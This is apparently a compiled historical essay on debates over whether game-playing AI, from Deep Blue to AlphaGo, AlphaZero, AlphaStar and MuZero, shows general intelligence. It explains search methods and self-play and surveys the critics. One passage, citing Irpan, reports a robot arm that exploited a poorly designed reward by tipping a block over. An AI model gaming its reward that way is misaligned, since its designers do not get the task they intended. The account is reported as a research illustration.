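# How opinion on the generality of game-playing AI changed, from Deep Blue to reasoning models

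## Chess as a test of intelligence, and the reaction to Deep Blue in 1997

AI researchers have written programs that play board games since the 1950s, hoping this would help them build machines for other tasks. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, but many researchers and commentators thought the result showed little about general intelligence. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that got much of its skill at the board game Go by playing against itself, persuaded many people that learning from games was a route to general intelligence after all. A few years later, language models replaced game-playing programs as the expected route, and since 2024 developers have used the kind of training behind AlphaGo on language models. No survey tracks opinion across the whole period, so this report relies on what named people published at the time.

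The debate over Deep Blue was about what a win at a game shows about other tasks. Generality here means the range of tasks a system can do, or learn to do, without being rebuilt for each one. A game-playing system can bear on generality in two ways: engineers may use its method to build a new system for another task, such as scheduling trains, or the trained chess player may itself be able to schedule trains. This distinction applies to Deep Blue too, although its makers set most of its chess knowledge by hand. Nobody in 1997 claimed that Deep Blue could do anything except play chess. Whether its methods were useful for anything else was a harder question, and people often confused the two.

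Deep Blue depended on game-tree search and an evaluation function. Game-tree search means working through possible moves and replies to choose the move with the best outcome. An evaluation function is a rule, hand-written or learned, that scores a position without playing it out. Reinforcement learning, which matters more for the later systems, is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing.

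### How a program chooses a chess move

The basic scheme is almost fifty years older than Deep Blue's victory. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) observed that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, so there are some 10^120 lines to follow. A machine that calculated one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

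So the program has to stop early and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's sample evaluation function gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead but has two more badly placed pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, slightly in White's favour.

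The program chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. The lowest score for each White move (+1, −7 and −6) is Shannon's, and the other six scores are filler.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What Black will allow |
|---|---|---|
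| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

White plays A. Move B could lead to the best score in the table, +9, but only if Black blundered. This procedure is called minimax, because one side minimises the score and the other maximises it, and it extends to any depth by alternating the two. Chess programmers call a single move by one side a ply, so this is a two-ply search. Once the program has seen the −7 under move B, it can skip B's other replies, because A already guarantees +1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, dates from the 1950s and saves a lot of computation without changing the answer.

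Shannon distinguished programs that examine every line to a fixed depth (type A) from programs that examine only the promising lines, as strong players do (type B), and he preferred type B. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess by Nathan Ensmenger (2011), reports, however, that programmers almost completely abandoned type B after a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s. Type A programs were easy to write, and they got stronger as computers got faster. Critics came to call this style of play, which relies on examining very many positions quickly, "brute force".

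### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

Shannon was interested in chess mainly because he hoped the methods for playing it would serve as a "wedge" for other problems, among them translation, circuit design and logical deduction. He also noticed that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking. If a chess program worked, they would have to either accept that a machine can think or narrow the meaning of "thinking".

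Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the early chess programs. According to Ensmenger, in their 1958 paper they valued computer chess as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, and wanted a program to find good moves for the right reasons. Simon held that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1957, he had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

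Strong chess in a person seems to draw on planning, memory, judgement and imagination, which help with much else, so people reasoned that a machine that played as well must have these abilities too. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, took this argument furthest in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Ernest Davis, quotes his prediction that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone. Hofstadter thought any program that strong would be one "of general intelligence", and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. His claim was unusually testable, because an unbeatable chess program that could do nothing else would disprove it.

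### What Deep Blue did

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its designers, describes how they divided the search. A master processor searched the top of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. These searched a few plies deeper (a ply is one move by one player), then handed over to the chips, which usually searched the last four or five plies and scored the resulting positions. In the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. In three minutes it could search every line to a depth of about 12 plies.

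Searching every line to 12 plies is brute force, but Deep Blue's designers treated that depth as a minimum to guard against simple errors. Beyond it they wanted the search to be "highly non-uniform", because strong players calculate some lines far deeper than any uniform search could go. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to an opponent who clearly calculated further ahead. Deep Blue therefore gave a line of play credit when it contained forcing moves, such as a threat of mate or a move with only one good answer, and searched the line more deeply once it had enough credit. From tests on a one-processor version, Campbell and colleagues estimated that a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines to about 40. This reduced the depth of the rest of the search by roughly two plies.

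The evaluation function was also much more complex than Shannon's. Each chip recognised about 8,000 features of a position and added up their values. For example, a rook blocked by its own pawn got about half the credit it would get on an open file if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, because the file might soon open. The designers say this detail was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. After the 1996 match, which Kasparov won 4–2, they decided that the search was good enough and spent "the vast majority" of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They mostly kept the existing code for dividing the search among processors, even though they estimated its efficiency at only about 8 to 12 per cent.

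*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a comment in two separately written parts, gives opposing explanations for Deep Blue's improvement. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata concluded that most of the gain came from chess knowledge. They reasoned that Deep Blue had perhaps four or five moves to consider at each ply after pruning, so doubling its speed would let it search at most half a ply deeper, yet grandmasters who watched the rematch saw a change in the quality of its play.

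That argument is good, but it only compares two versions of the same machine. It explains how Deep Blue went from a respectable loss to a narrow win, but not how it became a match for Kasparov in the first place. For that, speed seems indispensable. After the 1996 match, Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told the journalist John Horgan that nobody in the 1950s would have guessed that near-champion play would take 100 million positions a second. His colleague Joseph Hoane told Horgan that techniques for imitating human judgement had "failed miserably" (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*).

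"Brute force" describes about half of Deep Blue. The other half was chess knowledge, and people tend to overlook that it did nothing to make the system more general. The 8,000 features were about chess, and people had set most of their values by hand. A grandmaster had compiled the opening book. The part of each chip that generated moves was an eight-by-eight array of circuits, laid out like a chessboard. If anything in Deep Blue could carry over to other problems, it was the search, which critics found the least intelligent part and which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended in 2019.

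### The dismissals

Several of the best-known opinions of Deep Blue date from February 1996, when it had just lost to Kasparov. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice in the first game as "extremely human" and as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Most of the academics who spoke to the New York Times that month were less impressed. The Spokesman-Review also ran the article with their comments, as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

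John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, told the paper that chess is mathematically trivial, since both players see everything and every position has a best move. He considered a machine that plays it better than people do no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better. But the existence of a best move doesn't help anyone who, by Shannon's estimate, would need 10^90 years to find it. Searle also argued that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that a chess computer does not worry about its next move. That may be true, but it is a separate question from generality, because a machine could lack all experience and still do a very wide range of tasks.

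Hofstadter took back his prediction in the same article. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. He now realised that it didn't, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess much as one can fly without flapping wings. He attributed his change of mind to a decade of progress in computer chess. Ensmenger places the remark after the 1997 defeat, but Hofstadter made it more than a year earlier. He still believed that music and literature required thought, so he had taken the second of the two options Shannon offered in 1950, which was to narrow the concept of thinking.

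Davis, writing between the 1996 and 1997 matches, agreed that events had refuted Hofstadter's 1979 prediction. He noted that Deep Blue could not state whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate is. But he thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that the ability to abstract matters. His evidence was that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering towards those weaknesses. Davis held that this ability would matter whoever won the next match. That is plausible, but after Deep Blue won the rematch, the chess no longer supported it.

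In May 1997, with the rematch level and one game to play, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter argued in Time that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. People need a mind to do arithmetic, he reasoned, but we take calculators as evidence that arithmetic can be done without one, not that calculators have minds. Most of the essay is about wanting and feeling, so it is open to the same objection as Searle's. But Gelernter does address generality in one sentence, saying that simulating thought in general had proved considerably harder than solving a "particular, sharply defined problem".

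IBM agreed with the sceptics. "This chess project is not AI," the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan three weeks after the 1996 match. In his view, people call a problem AI until they understand it, and then they call it computation. Campbell added that chess playing had no bearing on whether computers can think. In the FAQ on its website, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

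### The dissent

That answer annoyed Richard Korf, who responded in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, written before the 1997 result. IBM seemed to him to equate AI with imitating human thought, though the field had always been broader. Deep Blue used alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, ideas that researchers had developed for problems like chess in the first years of AI. Korf argued that if any technique deserved to be called AI, this one did. He suspected that IBM avoided the term because it had a bad reputation, and he worried that if every successful branch of a field stopped using the field's name, only the failures would still carry it. Korf was surely right about the history, but a technique can belong to AI and still be narrow, so his argument doesn't show whether Deep Blue's approach was general.

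Simon went further, saying in February 1996 that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because it combined brute force with selectivity, a sense of where to look for an answer. He thought people also combine the two, but in different proportions. He admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. In August 1997 he and Munakata discussed what the match meant for other work. They listed promising applications for AI methods as a whole, from weather forecasting to medical diagnosis, but did not trace any of them to Deep Blue. They argued that programmers could not go on writing in patterns by hand, and that a system like Deep Blue ought to learn from published games and its own analyses. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already improved its evaluations through experience in the late 1950s.

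Drew McDermott (1997) responded in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of his New York Times article of May 14. McDermott, who taught AI, had told his students the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He readily agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because its abilities were so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won.

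McDermott rejected the argument that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, will have to build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. If a grandmaster's skill came from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, the right one would seem to the grandmaster just to come to mind, and we would call that insight. The same procedure written as a program would look as laborious as Deep Blue. People who say that grandmasters don't search millions of positions are relying on introspection, which McDermott considered a poor guide to how thinking works.

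McDermott called the machine a "little bit" intelligent, and said that denying it thinks about chess is like denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. Hofstadter used the same image to make the opposite point. He compared thought to flapping, a particular process that the machine had managed without, whereas McDermott compared it to flying. Deep Blue is no more general on either view, and McDermott's essay is useful mainly because it separates the complaint that the machine was narrow from the complaint that it was "blind". Narrowness can be tested by giving the machine another task, but "blindness" would count against every machine whose workings anyone could explain.

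### McCarthy's fruit flies, and Go

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had no doubt that machines could be intelligent. But in *AI as Sport*, a review published in Science on June 6, 1997, he complained that computer chess had stopped teaching anybody anything. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy compared chess programmers to geneticists who took up racing their flies. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he thought showed how little the field understood. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

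McCarthy's argument concerned whether the methods of chess programs transfer to other problems, and he named human methods that he thought the programs had given up. People discard most moves without examining them. Programs did too until about 1969, when programmers found that programs played better if they examined every move, because the early ones sometimes discarded good moves. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but its successors rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a board into regions, study each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy suggested that on a board 8 squares by 32, humans would play almost as well as before, while the programs could no longer search deeply. His point about dividing the board was strong, but he was a little hard on Deep Blue, whose deeper search of forcing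 lines was a form of selection.

McCarthy used Go as his evidence. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361. Searching every line four plies deep means examining about 2.6 million positions in chess and up to 17 billion in Go. Without pruning, the Go search would have taken Deep Blue more than two minutes, even if a Go position were as quick to score as a chess position. A Go program has to discard moves without examining them, which chess programmers had largely given up trying to do well. McCarthy thought it also has to divide the board, and nobody knew how to make a computer do that effectively. Go programs were therefore very weak. Campbell had said in 1996 that people were so far ahead at Go that the contest was "just not interesting".

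In *What is artificial intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for general readers, McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and expected research to overcome it sooner or later. He wrote that a program's abilities correspond to the mechanisms its designers understand well enough to put in, so he assumed that no one could write a good Go program until someone had worked out how people play the game.

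## AlphaGo and the case that game-playing methods are general, 2016 to 2019

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, four games to one. Nobody had worked out how people play Go, though McCarthy had thought this would be necessary. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, had the program learn Go from examples and practice. If engineers didn't need to understand Go to build a machine that played it, they might not need to understand other tasks either. This is the main reason AlphaGo looked like a step towards general intelligence when Deep Blue had not.

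### How AlphaGo was trained

According to Dean's lecture note *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), a game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, giving a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. In 2006 Go programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the tree instead of examining every line. The program simulates thousands of games from the current position, steering each one towards moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It then finishes the game with quick, partly random moves and records who won. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that this upset researchers used to minimax, because the new method skipped moves by design and still played much better. Programs using it reached strong amateur level and stayed there for years.

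AlphaGo kept this search and added neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. DeepMind described the system in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published in Nature in January 2016.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million moves by strong players. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), a post by two of the system's developers, reports that the network learned to predict the human move 57 per cent of the time, against a previous record of 44 per cent. Without any search, this network won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of the older kind.

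DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system plays against copies of itself, in this case earlier versions. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This rule is crude because it also rewards bad moves in won games, but over more than a million games such errors mostly cancel out. Dean notes that the improved network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, again without search.

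A second network, the value network, takes the place of Shannon's evaluation function and estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so a network trained on whole games tended to memorise them.

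During a match, the policy network suggested moves for the search to examine, and the value network scored the positions it reached. AlphaGo averaged this score equally with the result of a fast simulated game. DeepMind used the imitation network to suggest moves, even though the self-play version was stronger on its own, because the whole program played better that way. In the Nature paper, DeepMind attributed this to people spreading their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on one. Self-play therefore influenced AlphaGo's moves mostly through the value network.

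### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers found that the policy network had put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. Dean quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

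If the policy network suggests the moves, how can the program choose one that the network considers so unlikely? In each simulation, the search tries the move with the highest score on this formula, which Plaat gives in a slightly different notation:

score = average result + 5 × P × √n / (1 + m)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations so far, and m is how many of them tried this move. The second part of the formula is a bonus for exploring, which shrinks each time the move is tried and grows as other moves are tried instead. The constant 5 is high compared with the values below 0.75 used in earlier Go programs, so AlphaGo explored a great deal.

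Suppose that results run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), an untried move counts as 0, and only two moves matter. The ordinary move has a probability of 0.5, and its simulations average +0.025. Move 37 has a probability of 0.0001, and when the search finally tries it, the result is +0.2. These numbers are invented, except for the constant and the 0.0001.

| Simulations so far | Score of the ordinary move | Score of move 37 | Tried next |
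|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.025 + 0.050 = 0.075 | 0 + 0.025 = 0.025 | Ordinary move |
| 10,000 | 0.025 + 0.025 = just under 0.050 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | Move 37 |
| 10,001 | 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.050 | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 | Move 37 |

If further simulations of move 37 keep averaging about +0.2, the search keeps trying it. After about 10,000 more simulations, it has tried move 37 more often than the ordinary move, so AlphaGo plays move 37, because it always plays the move it has tried most. If the first result had been −0.2, the search would have gone back to the ordinary move and not tried move 37 again for more than 800,000 simulations.

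The 1 in 10,000 measures how rarely a strong human would play the move, while the search and the value network judged the move to be good. Move 37 is therefore decent evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate people. The same mechanism can also fail. In the fourth game, the policy network also gave Lee's 78th move a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (Cade Metz, *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future*, 2016). AlphaGo replied badly and lost its only game of the match.

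Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, calls move 37 creative. But in Fast Company's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, an interview for the match's tenth anniversary, he said that real out-of-the-box creativity would mean inventing a game as deep and beautiful as Go.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo still relied heavily on human knowledge. It had first learned from human games, and its networks received 48 grids of information about each position, including hand-designed features such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used neither human games nor hand-designed features. Its only inputs were the stones in the current and last few positions and whose turn it was. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program had one network where AlphaGo had several,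 and that it no longer played out fast games to the end.

AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights, so its first games were random. For every move, the search ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better training examples. Plaat estimates that the search still added around 2,000 Elo points at the end of training. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

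After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, a larger run beat AlphaGo Master, which The Independent identifies as Ke Jie's opponent, by 89 to 11. AlphaGo Zero used four specialised chips to play, which Scientific American compares with 48 for the Lee version. The magazine mistakenly says that the four chips did the training. Training the network alone took 64 graphics processors, and generating the games took more.

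AlphaZero followed in December 2017. DeepMind removed the remaining features that suited only Go, such as using eight rotated and reflected copies of each position, and applied the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against the leading programs.

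| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero's training took only hours because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games. Some chess programmers thought the match was unfair to Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind responded to this criticism in the version of the paper published in Science in 2018, which reported a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

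In chess, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, almost 900 times as many. Deep Blue had averaged 126 million. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's search arguably more "human-like" and compared it to the selective search that Shannon had preferred in 1950. The smaller search only partly answers the complaint about brute force, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations was a pass through a deep neural network and took far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's. AlphaZero also trained on 44 million games, far more than a person needs to become a grandmaster. McCarthy's complaint about how much computing Deep Blue needed would apply to AlphaZero too.

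AlphaZero's method clearly transferred to new tasks, since DeepMind changed very little between the games, but the trained systems did not transfer. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and Plaat points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Engineers also had to describe each game's board and moves to the network, which took 17 grids of input for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi.

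### The argument over generality

DeepMind claimed from the start that its methods were general. In January 2016, Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo's methods "general purpose" and hoped to extend them to problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis. In the 2017 paper on AlphaZero, DeepMind wrote of superhuman performance in "many challenging domains", although it had tested the program on three board games. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist outside DeepMind, took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those relying on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

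Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more cautious in his 2017 essay *AlphaGo, in Context*, published just after AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie. He considered AlphaGo a narrow system and listed the properties of Go that had made it possible. Go involves no chance, both players see the whole board, the possible moves form a finite list, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Games are short and have a clear result, so a program can practise millions of times, and there are large collections of human games to start from. A robot that has to pick objects out of a box has almost none of these advantages. It can't easily try a grip millions of times, and a simulator only approximates how a real object will slip.

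AlphaGo Zero made the last item on Karpathy's list unnecessary five months later, but it used all the others. The list implies that the method should work on other problems that a computer can simulate exactly and score automatically, and this is roughly what happened. Dean reports that specialised descendants of AlphaGo later brought improvements of 5 to 30 per cent in areas such as chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting routines.

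AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific success, is a doubtful example of game-playing methods proving general. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news retrospective, presents it as an extension of AlphaGo's self-play. Dean doubts that AlphaFold inherited its ideas from AlphaGo, and she is right, because AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined. AlphaGo may have influenced it in a different way, by giving DeepMind the confidence and the money to attempt it.

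Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed the claim that AlphaGo Zero had started from nothing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that DeepMind had built in the rules and the tree search, and used a network that treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs on the board. He concluded that the AlphaGo programs were evidence for giving machines more innate structure, and that systems for the everyday world would need built-in notions of objects, places and causes. Silver and colleagues had already partly conceded the point about the network, writing that it suited Go better than chess or shogi. But AlphaZero won at those too, so the built-in structure can't have needed to match the game very closely. Marcus was right that AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate, but results from board games couldn't show whether tasks outside games need much more built-in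 structure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether one AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought not, because he believed that competence depends on many separate tools and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, which no single project could replace at once. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that people had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and that AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that success at one narrow task is little evidence of how many tools a general system would need.

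Hanson had the stronger argument, and Karpathy's list shows why. The rules of Go determine which moves win, so a program that knows them can rediscover centuries of human knowledge by playing. Most knowledge can't be learned this way. For example, a program couldn't find out which drugs damage the liver through any amount of self-play. Yudkowsky did establish that where a program can practice easily and the score is reliable, human expertise can be much easier to surpass than it looks.

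### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued from these results and Deep Blue's that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their methods, which helps at first. Then computers become cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computing overtakes theirs. He named search and learning as two such methods, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

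Sutton argued that the massive brute-force search critics had complained about in Deep Blue was the part worth keeping, because it would help with other problems and improve with every generation of hardware. He recalled that the researchers who had favoured human knowledge "were not good losers". Search also won out over human knowledge in Go, though learning by self-play now mattered just as much.

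Deep Blue is an awkward example, however, since much of its improvement before the 1997 rematch probably came from hand-built chess knowledge. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish supports Sutton much better, because a learned evaluation replaced one that people had refined for decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks.

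Sutton recommended methods that are general in the sense that engineers can use them on many problems. He did not say that a system trained on games could do anything else. Search also requires a way to predict what an action will lead to. DeepMind's MuZero later learned to do this itself, but in 2019 the famous examples still relied on exact rules.

### AlphaGo in China

AlphaGo's effect on public opinion was probably greatest in East Asia, where Go has the most prestige. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who had run Google's business in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched the match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind estimated a little over 200 million viewers worldwide, so the figure for China is hard to trust, but the audience was clearly very large.

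In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen. Ke had put his chances at 60 to 70 per cent, according to 吳, but lost all three games and wept during the last. Few people in China could watch live. The Guardian (2017), in *China censored Google's AlphaGo match against world's best Go player*, reported that the authorities had ordered websites and broadcasters not to carry live coverage.

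Kai-Fu Lee called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into expanding its space programme. Less than two months after Ke's defeat, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The timing suggests that the matches prompted the plan, but does not prove it.

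The dates rule this out for the Ke match, because China's science minister said in March 2017 that officials were already drafting an AI plan. The 2016 match could have had more influence, but Chinese AI policy predates it too. In July 2015 the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy for applying digital technology across the economy. Four government bodies followed this with a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, which is little time to write one from scratch. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise placed the 2017 plan in a long series of Chinese science and technology plans in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). The match more likely raised the priority of an existing policy and made it easier to win support for it.

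South Korea's response is easier to trace to AlphaGo. Two days after the Seoul match, its government announced about 1 trillion won (some $860 million) for AI over five years. Neither government was investing in game-playing specifically. China's plan covered chips, robots, medicine, policing and many other areas, so although it is good evidence that AlphaGo drew officials' attention to AI, it is weak evidence that they thought self-play would lead to general intelligence.

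## Language models overtake game-trained agents, 2018 to 2023

Game-playing agents kept improving after AlphaZero, and in 2019 they beat professionals at two video games much messier than Go. Yet within about two years, language models had started to replace them as the expected route to general AI. Each agent could still play only its own game, and the methods used to build them had brought modest gains outside games.

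### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 lacks several of the advantages that Karpathy had listed for Go. Two teams of five fight over a map, each seeing only the area near its own units, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It learned by self-play, without human games or tree search. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. According to OpenAI (2019), it trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

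OpenAI then let anyone play against its Dota program online for four days. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although its opponents had abandoned more than two-fifths of the games it won. It played a reduced version of Dota with 17 of the 117 characters, and programmers had scripted some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. Its range was hard to widen even within this one game. OpenAI spent several weeks trying to extend it to 25 characters, but could not get the new ones to professional level in time for the match.

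DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. *AlphaStar* (2019) describes 5–0 wins over two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, after each agent had trained on up to 200 years of play. Komincz then beat a newer version that had to move the camera around the map as people do. By October 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players on the game's official server. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected this for perhaps another couple of years.

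AlphaStar also learned from recorded human games, which AlphaGo Zero had not needed. Imitating these games was enough to put it above 84 per cent of players before any reinforcement learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that, in a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data was rated below the game's own "Very Easy" opponent. An agent that experiments at random will almost never find the thousands of steps it takes to build an air force and use it well. At this scale, self-play couldn't replace human knowledge in StarCraft the way it had in Go.

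### Irpan's objections

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, had explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (February 2018) why such successes were hard to repeat elsewhere. He wrote that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70 per cent of the time.

Irpan's first complaint was that training took too much experience. One of the best systems for Atari video games needed about 83 hours of play to match a typical human score, on games that most people pick up within minutes. Rewards were also hard to design. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block, and it learned to tip the block over. Training was unstable too. When Irpan ran the same program ten times on a very simple task,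 balancing a pendulum, three runs failed, though all ten differed only in their random starting numbers.

Irpan also doubted that the trained systems could cope with anything new. In one experiment, pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing each other. When the researchers matched an agent with an opponent from another run of the same training, the agents no longer played properly.

The success of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not refute these objections, because Dota 2 and StarCraft II still offered the clear score and almost unlimited practice that Karpathy had listed among Go's advantages. OpenAI admitted that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Better results in games were therefore weak evidence about performance on other tasks. Researchers disagreed even within one laboratory at the Technion in Israel. Replying to Irpan two years later,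 Tessler wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of these problems, while *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, from the same laboratory, found no sign yet that the pessimists were wrong.

### MuZero outside games

MuZero, which DeepMind described in Nature in December 2020, removed the need for exact rules, another item on Karpathy's list. One of its networks turns what the program observes into a set of numbers. A second predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow, and a third suggests actions and estimates the final result. The tree search runs on these predictions. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games. David Silver told the BBC, in *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, that this mattered because we have no rulebook for the real world.

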